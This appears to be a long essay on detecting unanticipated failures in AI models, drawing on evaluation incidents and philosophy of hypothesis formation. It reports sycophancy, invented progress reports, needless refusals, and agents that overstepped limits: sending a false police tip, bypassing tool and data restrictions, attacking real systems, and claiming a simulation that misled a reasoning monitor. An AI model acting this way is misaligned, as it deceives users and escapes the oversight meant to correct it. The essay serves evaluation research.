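Most language model failures produce nothing like a crash. The model returns fluent text whether it is right or wrong, and the same sentence can be correct in one conversation and false in another. For example, "I've just checked live prices" is a fault only if no search took place. Many wrong results in ordinary software don't cause a crash either, and some programs hide the error signals they do produce. *Oracles for Random Testing* gives the example of a Java program that catches every error and carries on. Similarly, a travel assistant hides a fault from the traveller if it receives an error from the fare service and writes a confident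 reply anyway.

AI agents do produce a few general signals of failure. A tool call may have the wrong format, or a run may go on for hours without finishing. If a test is supposed to have no internet connection, any contact with an outside website is a sign of trouble, whatever the model was trying to do. These signals cover only a small part of what can go wrong, and none of them would reveal that an agent had only pretended to check a price.

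### People as graders

When no automatic oracle is adequate, a person has to judge. Barr and colleagues call the human tester the final source of information, because people know norms and expectations that nobody has written down. A person who reads one of the 30 transcripts can object to the pretended search without having thought of that failure before. People can also set a new standard, such as how old a fare can be and still count as live, whereas an automatic comparison could at most flag the question.

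The drawback is that reading takes time. Barr and colleagues describe research that tries to reduce this time, partly by making test cases shorter and more realistic. In one group of case studies, people judged test strings faster and more accurately when the strings resembled ordinary language. Real conversations may therefore help graders recognise failures, as well as helping evaluators encounter them.

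### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and the company began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing the update. The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it when their ratings and habits were compared with those of other users. Internal experts also talked to the model, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on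 a release measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial may have been misleading, because it judged the update by the same kind of rating used to train it. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable replies. If people tend to approve of being flattered, sycophancy improves the score, and a larger trial would only have measured that approval more precisely.

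The reach step succeeded, since the expert testers noticed a change in the model. Recognition was partial, because some testers sensed a problem but were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. The process failed mainly at description. Nobody turned "slightly off" into a claim the company could have tested, such as "the model agrees with users when it should challenge them", so managers had to weigh a vague feeling against good metrics.

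OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. But the release tests were not designed to look for it. The case is therefore weak evidence about failures that nobody has heard of, though testers would presumably find those even harder to put into words.

OpenAI has since said that it will block a release because of testers' impressions even when the numbers look good, but this doesn't help anyone explain why testers feel uneasy. OpenAI also planned an optional early trial in which users could give direct feedback. A user who writes "it agrees with everything I say" gives the company much more information than one who clicks thumbs-up.

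### Failures found in tests built for something else

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, and one page had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, but the website contained no description.

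Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), a secondary account. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) made the case public on 9 October.

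An evaluator would be unlikely to put a murder tip on a list of test scenarios, but a random choice of webpages led to one. This supports the view that a broad sample can reach and record an unanticipated failure. But the failure went unrecognised for more than two months, although anyone who had read the transcript in July would probably have objected at once.

The test's instructions also left a gap. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), they forbade Claude to sign in anywhere, open an account, buy anything, give out personal details or send anything destructive, but they did not forbid it to fill in and send forms. A grader that checked only for those five actions might well have passed the false tip. The failure was of a new kind for that test, but recognising it didn't require a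 new standard, because the tip broke a norm that everyone accepts.

Anthropic's review covers three other categories of behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its tool for fetching webpages. Shortening a link is normally harmless, so a grader would see a problem only by knowing about the limits and noticing that the short link avoided them.

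Tests of hacking ability revealed more serious failures. In these exercises, a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag, from a target computer. Anthropic's prompts said there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open, and several models attacked real systems outside the exercise. Whether a model finds the flag is a sensible measure of hacking skill, but evaluators can't learn from it whose computers the model broke into.

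Anthropic reported three such incidents on 30 July 2026, after an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed one set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and it contained a fourth incident from January. The evidence had therefore been in storage for at least six months.

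Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The search flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Contact with the internet is a general signal, like a crash, but it is much less specific, since nearly all the flagged transcripts contained no incident this severe.

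A model's own explanations can also mislead a grader. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public store of Python code, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later tried a new monitor that reads models' written reasoning, the monitor missed this incident because it accepted the simulation claim.

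Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In their July report, they treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude's reasoning described the internet as simulated. After further experiments, they concluded in September that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that suited the task and had acted recklessly. In July they had recognised that something was wrong but misidentified it, as Priestley did when he first took oxygen for nitrous oxide.

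Anthropic says that its tests before release "did not anticipate" these incidents, but also that the incidents were not a new kind of misalignment, because it had seen milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness before. Both statements can be true. Recklessness could cover almost any harmful act that a model commits while trying to finish a task, but Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its boundaries.

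The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw related behaviour in its own hacking exercise with Mythos 5 and published its findings on 4 August. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organisations. At that rate, ten runs would have a 90% chance of including at least one case, so a small test was enough to find the behaviour.

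### Users' reactions as a general signal

Language models don't crash when they give bad advice, so OpenAI has tried using people's reactions as a sign of failure instead. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes judge models that search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood gets worse. Without a list of failures to look for, the judges then assess whether the assistant did something that might explain the change, and group similar cases together.

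Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to break the Model Spec. Sentiment is therefore useful for deciding which conversations to read, but it is weak evidence of a failure compared with a crash. If 2% of other conversations broke the Spec, about 4% of those with worsening sentiment would. The other 96% would comply with it, as when a traveller is upset because the flight really is full.

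The signal also misses failures that people enjoy or don't notice. A flattered user may become more cheerful, so this method might have overlooked much of GPT-4o's sycophancy. A traveller who believes the assistant checked a price when it only pretended to has no reason to be annoyed until the fare turns out to be wrong, and by then the conversation may be over.

Sometimes, though, users provide evidence that no grader could have found in the assistant's reply. One person asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, a request that could have meant either certain cells or whole rows. The assistant wrote code that deleted whole rows. The mistake became obvious only when the user wrote back that all the data had gone. Williams and colleagues' deployment simulations generate only the assistant's next reply, so they contain no such reaction.

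Sheahan gives seven examples, though how many are new kinds of failure is debatable. In one, the assistant promised to work in the background and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. In another, it kept insisting that there had been no recent earthquake in the user's area. Sheahan classes five as violations of the Model Spec and a sixth as borderline. The seventh, a message asking someone for a gift card, probably broke OpenAI's rules for users rather than its rules for models.

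A failure can break a written norm and still be new. The Model Spec already included "Be honest", but a tester wouldn't know from that to look for invented progress reports. A tester given a description of that specific failure could search for more examples. A better test of novelty would be whether OpenAI had already described the pattern. Sheahan doesn't compare the examples with an earlier list, so they show that judges can find failures without a list, but not that the failures were unknown to OpenAI.

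The borderline case comes closest to needing a new standard. The assistant ended eight replies in a row by asking whether the user wanted it to continue, when it could have taken the next step. Asking once is polite, but the repetition became a nuisance. The Model Spec warns against redundant text, but someone has to decide how many offers are too many. Sheahan suggests that users' reactions could show where the Model Spec gives too little guidance.

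Stronger judge models did better at this work when Sheahan tested three OpenAI models on a collection of harmless and problematic conversations. GPT-5 outperformed o3, which outperformed the older o1, both at finding real problems without false alarms and at rating their severity. This is encouraging, but the reference severity ratings came from human experts. If experts also decided which conversations contained a problem, a judge that noticed something they had missed would have been marked wrong. The comparison is therefore better evidence that judges are approaching human performance than that they can recognise problems people overlook.

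### How categories shape what a grader sees

Evaluators often give a judge model a list of failure types and ask it to sort transcripts into them. Beesetty set out to do this for mistakes in maths. Twelve models answered word problems in eleven languages, and Claude Sonnet 5 looked for evidence of each type of failure. In "Compositional Collapse", a model mentions an important detail and then drops or misuses it. In "Reasoning Drift", a model starts correctly, but a later step sets off a chain of errors. Another category covered badly formatted answers, and a residual category covered everything else.

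Of the 1,546 failures, 50.1% showed evidence of more than one category, and nearly all of these combined Collapse and Drift. The software gave each failure a single label by checking the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Collapse was the most common label in all twelve models when it was checked first, but Drift was the most common in eleven of them when the software checked for Drift first. Across all possible orders, the share of failures labelled Collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, although the transcripts and the judge's evidence stayed the same.

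Beesetty also asked native speakers to look for Collapse. Their agreement with the judge, measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.932 on whether an answer was correct but only 0.093 on whether the mistake was Collapse. When a second group of native speakers rated the same transcripts, the two groups agreed fairly well, at 0.659. People who had the same definition and example could therefore apply the category fairly consistently.

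Most of the difference came from the instructions. When Beesetty gave Claude Sonnet 5 the wording that the people had received, its agreement with the second group rose to 0.636 on the cases that both could decide. A judge model may therefore miss something it is capable of recognising because of how evaluators phrase the question. This is a problem for unanticipated failures, because nobody can write a careful definition and example of a failure they haven't thought of.

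One of the disagreements revealed a fault that was not on the list. Two of the problems asked what percentage of a group of puppies had spots. In the English version, Ibrahim has 702 puppies with spots, and the answer is 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out the words "with spots", which changes the answer to 99 out of 900, or 11%. Models that reasoned correctly from the translation answered 11%, and the test marked them wrong.

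The judge labelled 27 of these 32 answers as Collapse, while the two groups of native speakers gave that label to only 4 and 8. The residual category didn't help because it was only for failures that matched no other label, and the judge had already given most of these answers a familiar one. Similarly, a travel assistant that pretends to search and quotes the wrong fare could be recorded only as "wrong fact", which would hide the pretended search.

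Beesetty found the missing words by asking why people and the judge disagreed much more in some languages than in others, and then reading the problems. None of the twelve models had got either problem right in Bengali or Chinese, which was another clue. The second group of native speakers did their rating after this discovery but did not know about it. One of them wrote, unprompted, that the model had counted Ibrahim's puppies as unspotted "because spots were not mentioned."

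## Why a new failure kind needs a new hypothesis

The missing words were in Beesetty's files, but they explained nothing until somebody connected them with the disagreements between the judge and the native speakers. Philosophers have written about this kind of step for more than a century, and they disagree about how far logic or probability theory can account for it.

### Peirce on surprise

The American philosopher Charles Peirce used the word "abduction" for the reasoning by which people arrive at a hypothesis after a surprising event. In a 1903 lecture, whose manuscript is on the transcription site FromThePage, he said that an event that fulfils an expectation strengthens the habits of thought behind that expectation but "teaches us nothing new". A surprising event disturbs those habits, and people then want an idea that connects it with what they already know.

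Induction means extending what a sample shows to the rest of the population, whereas abduction means proposing an unobserved fact because it would explain an observed one. Peirce, who then called abduction "hypothesis", illustrated the difference with bags of beans in *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (1878). Someone uses induction when they take a handful of beans from a bag, see that they are all white and conclude that the whole bag is white. They use abduction if they find a handful of white beans on a table, notice that one of the bags nearby holds only white beans and guess that the handful came from that bag.

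A travel team that finds 30 missing searches in 1,000 runs and expects about 3% in the next 1,000 is using induction. A reviewer who proposes that the assistant pretends to search when the fare service is slow is using abduction. Peirce came to think that induction can only determine a value and that only abduction introduces new ideas. His position is close to the extrapolation view, as long as that view concerns only the counting. But a reviewer can use both induction and abduction on the same transcripts.

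The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Abduction* gives the pattern that Peirce thought made abduction a part of logic. In the travel case, it would go like this:

1. Surprisingly, 30 transcripts contain a claimed search but no search.
2. If the assistant pretended to search whenever the fare service was slow, such transcripts would be no surprise.
3. So there is reason to suspect that it does.

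In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that the hypothesis already appears in the second line of this pattern. The reviewer must therefore have thought of it before the reasoning starts. The pattern can show why an idea deserves a test, but not how anyone comes up with the idea. Its conclusion is also weak, because other hypotheses would explain the transcripts too. For example, the logging software may have dropped some entries.

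In the bean example, the person already knew what was in the bag and only had to connect it with the beans on the table. Similarly, a reviewer who had read about GPT-5.1's calculator hacking would only have to recognise a familiar pattern in the travel logs, but one who had never heard of a model faking a tool call would have to invent the idea. Peirce used one word for both, but only invention can produce a description of a failure that nobody knows about yet.

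### Popper on observation

People can be surprised only if they expected something. The philosopher Karl Popper went further and argued that people can't observe anything without a prior conjecture or interest. In a 1953 lecture, he recalled telling physics students in Vienna to observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. Popper thought the instruction made no sense without an answer, because observers have to choose what to observe, and they need a problem or a point of view to do that.

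He similarly argued that two things are alike only in certain respects, and that which respects matter depends on what someone is interested in. A reviewer who sorts transcripts by topic will put the 30 pretended searches among hundreds of ordinary questions about fares, while one who sorts by tool calls will put them in a group of their own. Even sorting by similarity therefore involves a conjecture about what matters.

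Popper recognised that this could lead to an endless regress, since conjectures guide observations and earlier observations usually prompt those conjectures. He replied that the series goes back to expectations people are born with, which may be false. Unlike Peirce, he didn't think that inventing a hypothesis belongs to logic. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he left it to psychology and said that logic deals only with testing.

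Readers can notice a failure they never imagined if they have an expectation about normal behaviour. Anyone who expects the log to show a search whenever the assistant says it has searched can notice the 30 exceptions without having thought that an assistant might pretend. Popper's argument that readers see only what their conjectures lead them to look for therefore supports the extrapolation view less than it seems to, because the conjecture doesn't have to be about the failure. Describing normal behaviour is usually much easier than foreseeing all the ways it could go wrong.

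### The trick playing cards

In 1949 the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman published an experiment on how expectations affect what people see. They showed 28 students one playing card at a time, at first for a hundredth of a second and then for longer. Some cards were normal, and others had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts.

The students needed an average of 28 milliseconds to recognise a normal card and 114 milliseconds to recognise a trick card. At short exposures they nearly always mistook a trick card for a normal one, without hesitation. For instance, they might call the black four of hearts a four of spades. At longer exposures they began to sense that something was wrong. Some said that the red six of spades was purple, or that it was black with a red border. Most then identified the card correctly, sometimes quite suddenly, and after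 two or three trick cards they had little trouble with the rest. But even with a full second to look, they failed to identify about a tenth of the trick cards.

Kuhn used the experiment as a simple model of scientific discovery. At first people see what they expect, even when an anomaly is in front of them. Then they notice that something is wrong, and finally they change their categories until the anomaly is what they expect. Kuhn concluded that people notice an anomaly only against a background of expectation, and that more precise expectations make them more sensitive to anomalies. A reader who expects only that the travel assistant will "behave properly" will seldom be surprised, but any of the 30 transcripts should surprise a reader who expects a tool call for every claimed search.

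Some cases in AI testing resemble stages of the experiment. The experts who thought the sycophantic GPT-4o "felt" slightly off were like the students who saw a black card with a red border. Beesetty's judge model labelled correct reasoning from a faulty translation as Collapse, a mistake similar to that of the students who mistook a black heart for a spade.

The comparison has limits, because the students only glimpsed each card, whereas a reviewer can read a transcript for an hour. Kuhn allowed that the experiment might be only a metaphor for discovery. The students also already knew the colours, numbers and suits, and only the combinations were new. The experiment is therefore better evidence about failures that combine familiar features, such as a claimed search and an empty log, than about failures people lack the concepts to describe.

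### No room for a new hypothesis

After thinking of a new hypothesis, people have to decide how strongly to believe it. Zabell points out that the usual Bayesian method has no place for an outcome nobody had considered, and the same is true of explanations. The method divides a total probability of 1 among the stated hypotheses, then shifts probability towards those that made the evidence more likely.

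A reviewer looks at the first four fare conversations from a slow afternoon and finds that all four logs lack the search. The reviewer has thought of two explanations and considers them equally likely at the start:

- L: the logging software loses 2% of entries at random.
- S: the assistant skips the search in a random 10% of fare conversations.

The chance of four missing searches in a row is 0.02⁴, or about 0.00000016, if L is true, and 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, if S is true. S is now 625 times as probable as L and has 99.8% of the total probability. But the evidence was very unlikely under S too. S has nearly all the probability only because the evidence was even less likely under L and there were no other hypotheses.

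Then the reviewer thinks of a third explanation:

- D: when the fare service is slow, the assistant skips the search 80% of the time.

If D is true, the chance of four missing searches is 0.8⁴, or 41%, about 4,100 times as high as under S. But the reviewer has already divided all the probability between L and S, leaving none for D. Bayes's rule multiplies a hypothesis's earlier probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, so D stays at zero however strongly the evidence favours it.

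In *The Problem of New Theories*, Aronowitz separates two questions that this raises: how people should adjust their beliefs when a new possibility occurs to them, and whether coming up with the possibility can itself be a rational way of learning. Most of the mathematical work deals with the first question.

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised the problem in 1980. He expected Bayesians to reply that an ideal reasoner would have thought of every theory at the start. As Aronowitz explains, Glymour thought this reply defeated the purpose of using Bayesian theory to understand scientific argument, because even ideal scientific argument involves new theories.

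### The catch-all hypothesis

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested that people reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, namely that the truth is something not yet proposed. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, its probability can come from this reserve.

To update on the evidence with Bayes's rule, the reviewer has to know how probable four missing searches would be if "something else" were true, and nobody can work this out for explanations that nobody has stated. Yet this probability can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the reviewer gives "something else" 10% and divides the rest equally between L and S. S ends up with 99.8% if "something else" could never produce four missing searches, but with 0.09% if it would produce them half the time. In 1990 the philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote of the catch-all's "utter intractability" and concluded that scientists should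 only compare the hypotheses they have.

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, De Canson replies that people sometimes know quite a lot about the catch-all "something else". In her example, a person receives a wrapped book and has considered only novels and poetry. If the giver loves experimental literature, the person has good reason to think the book is neither, without knowing what else it might be. De Canson adds that ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to assess, so this difficulty is not unique to catch-alls.

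She is right that an unstated possibility can have a reasonable probability. A team can use the Good–Turing method, for example, to estimate how often an unfamiliar kind of failure will occur in similar conversations. But the reviewer can't use it to work out how likely "something else" was to produce four missing searches on a slow afternoon. To do that, the reviewer needs to know something about what the alternatives might be, as the person with the book does.

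In 2016 the philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed a repair that keeps the catch-all but gives it no definite probability. The reviewer can still say that S is 625 times as probable as L, because the unknown quantities cancel when one probability is divided by the other. When the reviewer thinks of D, they take it out of the catch-all and judge how plausible it would have seemed at the start. If D would have seemed a tenth as plausible as S, the four transcripts make D about 410 times as probable as S, while S stays 625 times as probable as L. The transcripts can therefore support D even though the reviewer read them before thinking of it.

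This repair lets the reviewer conclude only that D is far more probable than the other listed explanations, not that D is probably true. The reviewer also has to judge D's initial plausibility in hindsight, and may overestimate it because the idea came from the same four transcripts.

The mathematics also doesn't produce D, which somebody has to think of. At most, it can give the reviewer a reason to look for a new explanation, as it does here. S, the best explanation on the list, gave a 66% chance that none of the four searches would be missing and only a 1 in 10,000 chance of what actually happened.

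### Explanations nobody has thought of

Peirce accepted, in *§2. Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, that something inconceivable today may be conceivable and even probable tomorrow. In 2006, the philosopher Kyle Stanford based an argument about science on a related idea. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals. Stanford studied historical cases in which they did this but overlooked alternatives that later scientists took seriously. He concluded that today's best theories in fundamental science probably have equally plausible rivals that nobody has thought of.

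*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* puts the argument in Bayesian terms. If there is probably an unstated theory as plausible as the best one, then the catch-all, C, should have about the same probability as the best theory, B. Even after scientists have eliminated every other stated theory, the probability of B is only

P(B) / (P(B) + P(C))

which is about one half. Scientists can't easily raise it further, because it is hard to find evidence against a theory that nobody has stated.

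The paper replies that Stanford's history shows only that people are bad at noticing alternatives when they exist, not that there are always more to notice. Scientists could gain good evidence that they have run out of plausible alternatives if a theory survived for a very long time while many people, with different views and enough funding, tried hard to think of rivals and failed. That evidence might take generations to build up, so today's scientists may be contributing to work they won't live to see finished. In the meantime, the paper tentatively allows them to be more or less optimistic about their theories.

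A reviewer with a good explanation for the missing searches is in a similar position. Perhaps the assistant was reusing fares it had looked up earlier in the same conversation, which would explain the empty logs without assuming that it pretended to search. By the paper's reasoning, the lack of a better explanation supports the reviewer's own only if people have seriously looked for one, so one reviewer's failure to think of an alternative in an afternoon is weak evidence that there isn't one.

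### How beliefs should change when awareness grows

Philosophers and economists use the term awareness growth for when someone starts to consider a possibility they had not considered before. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* distinguishes two forms, refinement and expansion. In its example, a person wondering what film the local cinema is showing knows that it will be in French or German and has considered thrillers and comedies. Realising that the dialogue might be easy or difficult is refinement, because it divides the existing possibilities more finely. Realising that the film might be a drama is expansion, because it adds a new possibility.

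In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases called reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are two incompatible possibilities that the person had already considered, then

P(A)/P(B) = P⁺(A)/P⁺(B)

where P is the person's probability before awareness grows and P⁺ is the probability afterwards. Someone who thought a German film twice as likely as a French one should still think so after remembering that dramas exist. Wenmackers and Romeijn's repair follows the same rule, which is why S stayed 625 times as probable as L.

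Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule does not always hold. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You become convinced that the two are having an affair and are not just good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. This new possibility changes the ratio between the probabilities of friendship and an affair, making friendship relatively more likely than before.

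Refinement can have the same effect. When it occurs to the person at the cinema that the dialogue might be easy or difficult, they think the owner is simple-minded and probably chose something easy. They associate easy dialogue with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely, relative to a comedy, than it did before.

A defender of the rule could say that in these examples the person's awareness first grows without changing the ratios, and the person then learns something in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because it is hard to say what would prompt the learning. They conclude that a new possibility can change how a person understands all the old ones, so no part of the person's beliefs has to stay fixed. Aronowitz objects that an account with so much freedom is hard to prove wrong.

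De Canson rejects the distinction between refinement and expansion. On the standard Bayesian account, anyone who has a belief about "a novel or poetry" also has a belief about "neither a novel nor poetry". A person who learns about short stories therefore divides "neither" into short stories and everything else, without adding anything to the space of possibilities. In her view, awareness growth always means telling apart possibilities that one had lumped together.

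Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this describes the person's own point of view, because a well-defined idea of "everything else" would require some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, including those the person can't put into words. The disagreement is partly about whether someone who has never heard of short stories can already have a belief that covers them. A tester doesn't have to settle this, because on both accounts the person can pick out short stories only after hearing of them.

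*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) connects this debate with the rules for predicting unseen species. Schipper proves that De Morgan's rule and its two best-known generalisations satisfy reverse Bayesianism.

It is easy to see why from the formula for a known kind. In the most general of these rules, a kind that has occurred n_j times in N cases has a probability of

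(n_j − α)/(N + θ)

of occurring next. Dividing this by the probability of another known kind, i, cancels N + θ and leaves (n_j − α)/(n_i − α). A case of some new kind adds 1 to N but changes neither n_j nor n_i, so the ratio stays the same.

Schipper also shows that treating the order of the cases as irrelevant does not guarantee this result. A rule that the philosopher Theo Kuipers proposed in 1973 breaks reverse Bayesianism. It compares known kinds by adding λ/k to the count of each, where λ is a fixed number and k is the number of known kinds. If wrong fares have occurred 30 times, needless refusals 10 times and λ is 10, the ratio between them is 35/15, or about 2.3. When a third kind turns up, the ratio rises to 2.5, although neither count has changed.

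A team that uses one of the three standard rules has therefore also accepted reverse Bayesianism, which is sensible while the labels on its old transcripts stay the same. Schipper notes that violating reverse Bayesianism can make sense when a discovery changes how people interpret earlier events, but such reinterpretation can't happen in the species-sampling problem. It happened to Beesetty, because the missing words changed the meaning of answers that the judge had labelled Collapse. Anyone who had used those labels to estimate the ratio of Collapse to Drift would have had to count again. Beesetty's discovery combined a new idea with new evidence, so it is not a clean counterexample to reverse Bayesianism. But it shows that testers shouldn't assume their old ratios will still hold after they discover a new kind of failure.

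### The broad-rule objection

Someone could object that the travel team never needed a new hypothesis. Before testing, it could have written the rule "the assistant must not act against the user's interests", which covers pretended searches, invented booking references and anything else that might go wrong. On this view no failure is ever new, because each one is an instance of a kind already on the list.

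The objection is partly right. In De Canson's terms, the broad rule includes the pretended search in the space of possibilities before anyone has thought of it, so the team doesn't have to give such a failure a probability of zero.

But a list can cover every possibility and still be too general to use. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* gives an example from the study of human origins. Either humans evolved only in Africa, only elsewhere, or in both, or they did not evolve, so one of these four options must be true. Yet as genetic data accumulated, researchers used it to compare much more detailed theories about how much different archaic populations had contributed to modern humans, and the list did not describe those theories.

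The broad rule has the same weakness. Suppose a grader applies it to 1,000 transcripts and fails 90, of which 30 contain pretended searches, 40 contain wrong facts and 20 contain needless refusals. All 90 get the same verdict, so the verdict doesn't show that the 30 pretended searches belong together. The only prediction it supports is that about 9 of the next 100 conversations will fail.

A reviewer then notices that the fare service was slow in 40 of the 1,000 runs, and that all 30 pretended searches were among those 40. The reviewer hypothesises that when the service is slow, the assistant often claims a search it did not make. This hypothesis distinguishes the 30 transcripts from the other 60 failures. It also predicts about 75 pretended searches in the next 100 slow conversations and hardly any in the next 100 fast ones. If the 100 slow conversations contained none, that would be strong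 evidence against the hypothesis. No result could count in the same way against the broad statement that the assistant sometimes acts against users' interests. Popper thought that a theory has more content the more it rules out, and by that standard the broad statement has very little.

The team might have found the pattern by comparing failure rates under different conditions, as a defender of the broad rule could reply, but someone or some program would first have had to pick out the speed of the fare service from countless other features of a conversation. Like Goodman's emeralds, the same 30 transcripts fit many descriptions, such as "replies sent between two and four o'clock". A team that chooses one description and expects it to hold in new cases has moved from odd cases to a hypothesis, even if it had the broad rule from the start.

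A description of a failure can also be too narrow or too broad to guide testing. "Odd glitch, run 412" is too narrow to predict anything, and "acts against the user's interests" is so broad that it predicts the same thing everywhere. "Claims a check it did not make" and "claims a fare search it did not make when the service is slow" fall between these extremes. Both fit all 30 transcripts, but the broader one also leads a tester to expect invented visa checks and invented phone calls to hotels.

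## Methods that propose new failure hypotheses

Several tools from 2025 and 2026 help turn transcripts into testable descriptions. They differ in what a person must supply before the tool starts, and this largely determines how new the findings can be.

### Searching for a failure that someone has named

Some tools start with a description of a failure and look for inputs that cause it. For example, researchers train investigator agents, which are language models that write prompts for another model. They pick a target behaviour, such as inventing a fact, and reward the investigator when a prompt produces it. The investigator may find a prompt that no person would have tried, but the failure it finds is one that somebody had already described. Other agents look for behaviours that researchers have planted in a model.

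*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents SURF, a search tool that needs no such training and uses only the target model's inputs and outputs. The researchers used it to look for cases where a surface feature of a prompt triggers a habitual response that doesn't suit the prompt. For example, when asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 may reply that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 5+8=13.

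The user of SURF first writes a rubric that describes the failure, such as contradicting people who are right. The tool also needs a fixed list of prompt attributes, like "the query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues took their list from a public set of training prompts. SURF then repeats four steps:

1. Draw up to five attributes and have a language model write a prompt with all of them. A round usually produces 360 prompts.
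2. Send the prompts to the target model, and have a judge model score each reply from 0 to 100 for how badly it breaks the rubric. Scores above 70 mean a clear failure.
3. Keep the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far. Give each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that have it.
4. Draw the next round's attributes in proportion to these weights.

Suppose SURF has kept three prompts. One scored 90 and combines formal language with finance, one scored 80 and combines finance with programming, and one scored 40 and is in Russian. Finance then has a weight of 170 out of a total of 380, so SURF will draw it about 45% of the time.

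Each search returned 75 prompts. When the rubric described refusing a harmless request, all 75 made Claude Sonnet 4.5 fail, but only one made Claude Opus 4.5 fail. These figures don't estimate how often the models refuse harmless requests in ordinary use, because the search keeps only the worst prompts it finds. But when Murray and colleagues reworded the top prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 replies to each version, the failures generally recurred in tens of percent of the replies.

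SURF finds new instances of a failure that its rubric already names. A person who reads the results may still notice a narrower pattern. For example, Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming question that mentioned invoices and vouchers, and GPT-5.1 answered a list of "if" sentences about the weather with computer code. A tester could check whether Sonnet 4.5 refuses programming questions that contain financial words, a hypothesis nobody gave to SURF. A companion tool, TURF, automates the search for such patterns by looking in the model's training data for the feature that triggers the behaviour. It therefore needs access to that data, and Murray and colleagues demonstrated it on Tülu 3, whose developers have published theirs.

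SURF would probably have trouble detecting the travel assistant's pretended searches even if its rubric described them. SURF's attributes describe what the user writes, but whether the assistant pretends to search depends on the speed of the fare service. SURF's judge also sees only the prompt and the reply, not the tool calls.

### Sorting failures that a grader has already recorded

Even when a grader only marks answers right or wrong, sorting the wrong answers by type of error can lead to a new description of how a model fails. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates both the search for wrong answers and the sorting.

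Their tool, ProbeLLM, starts with a few questions from an existing benchmark and has a language model write new ones. The writer can search the web and run code to work out the correct answers. The questions form a tree in which new questions grow from old ones. Some branches move to a different topic, to find failures elsewhere, and others change a question slightly, to see whether a failure recurs. To choose a branch, the tool calculates

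E/N + β√(ln M / N)

where N is the number of tests on the branch so far, E is how many of them failed, M is the number of tests on the parent branch, and β sets how strongly to favour neglected branches. Suppose β is 0.5 and the parent has had 12 tests. A branch with six failures in ten tests scores about 0.85, while one with a single failure in two tests scores about 1.06, so the tool explores the less-tested branch next.

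A second stage turns the failures into descriptions. GPT-5.2 writes a short account of how each wrong answer differs from the right one. Software then converts each question and its account into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and looks for dense clusters. For each cluster, a language model reads a few typical failures and some borderline ones, each paired with a similar question that the target model got right. It then describes in a sentence or two what the failures have in common. The paired successes are meant to keep the description from being too broad, the fault that made "acts against the user's interests" useless for testing.

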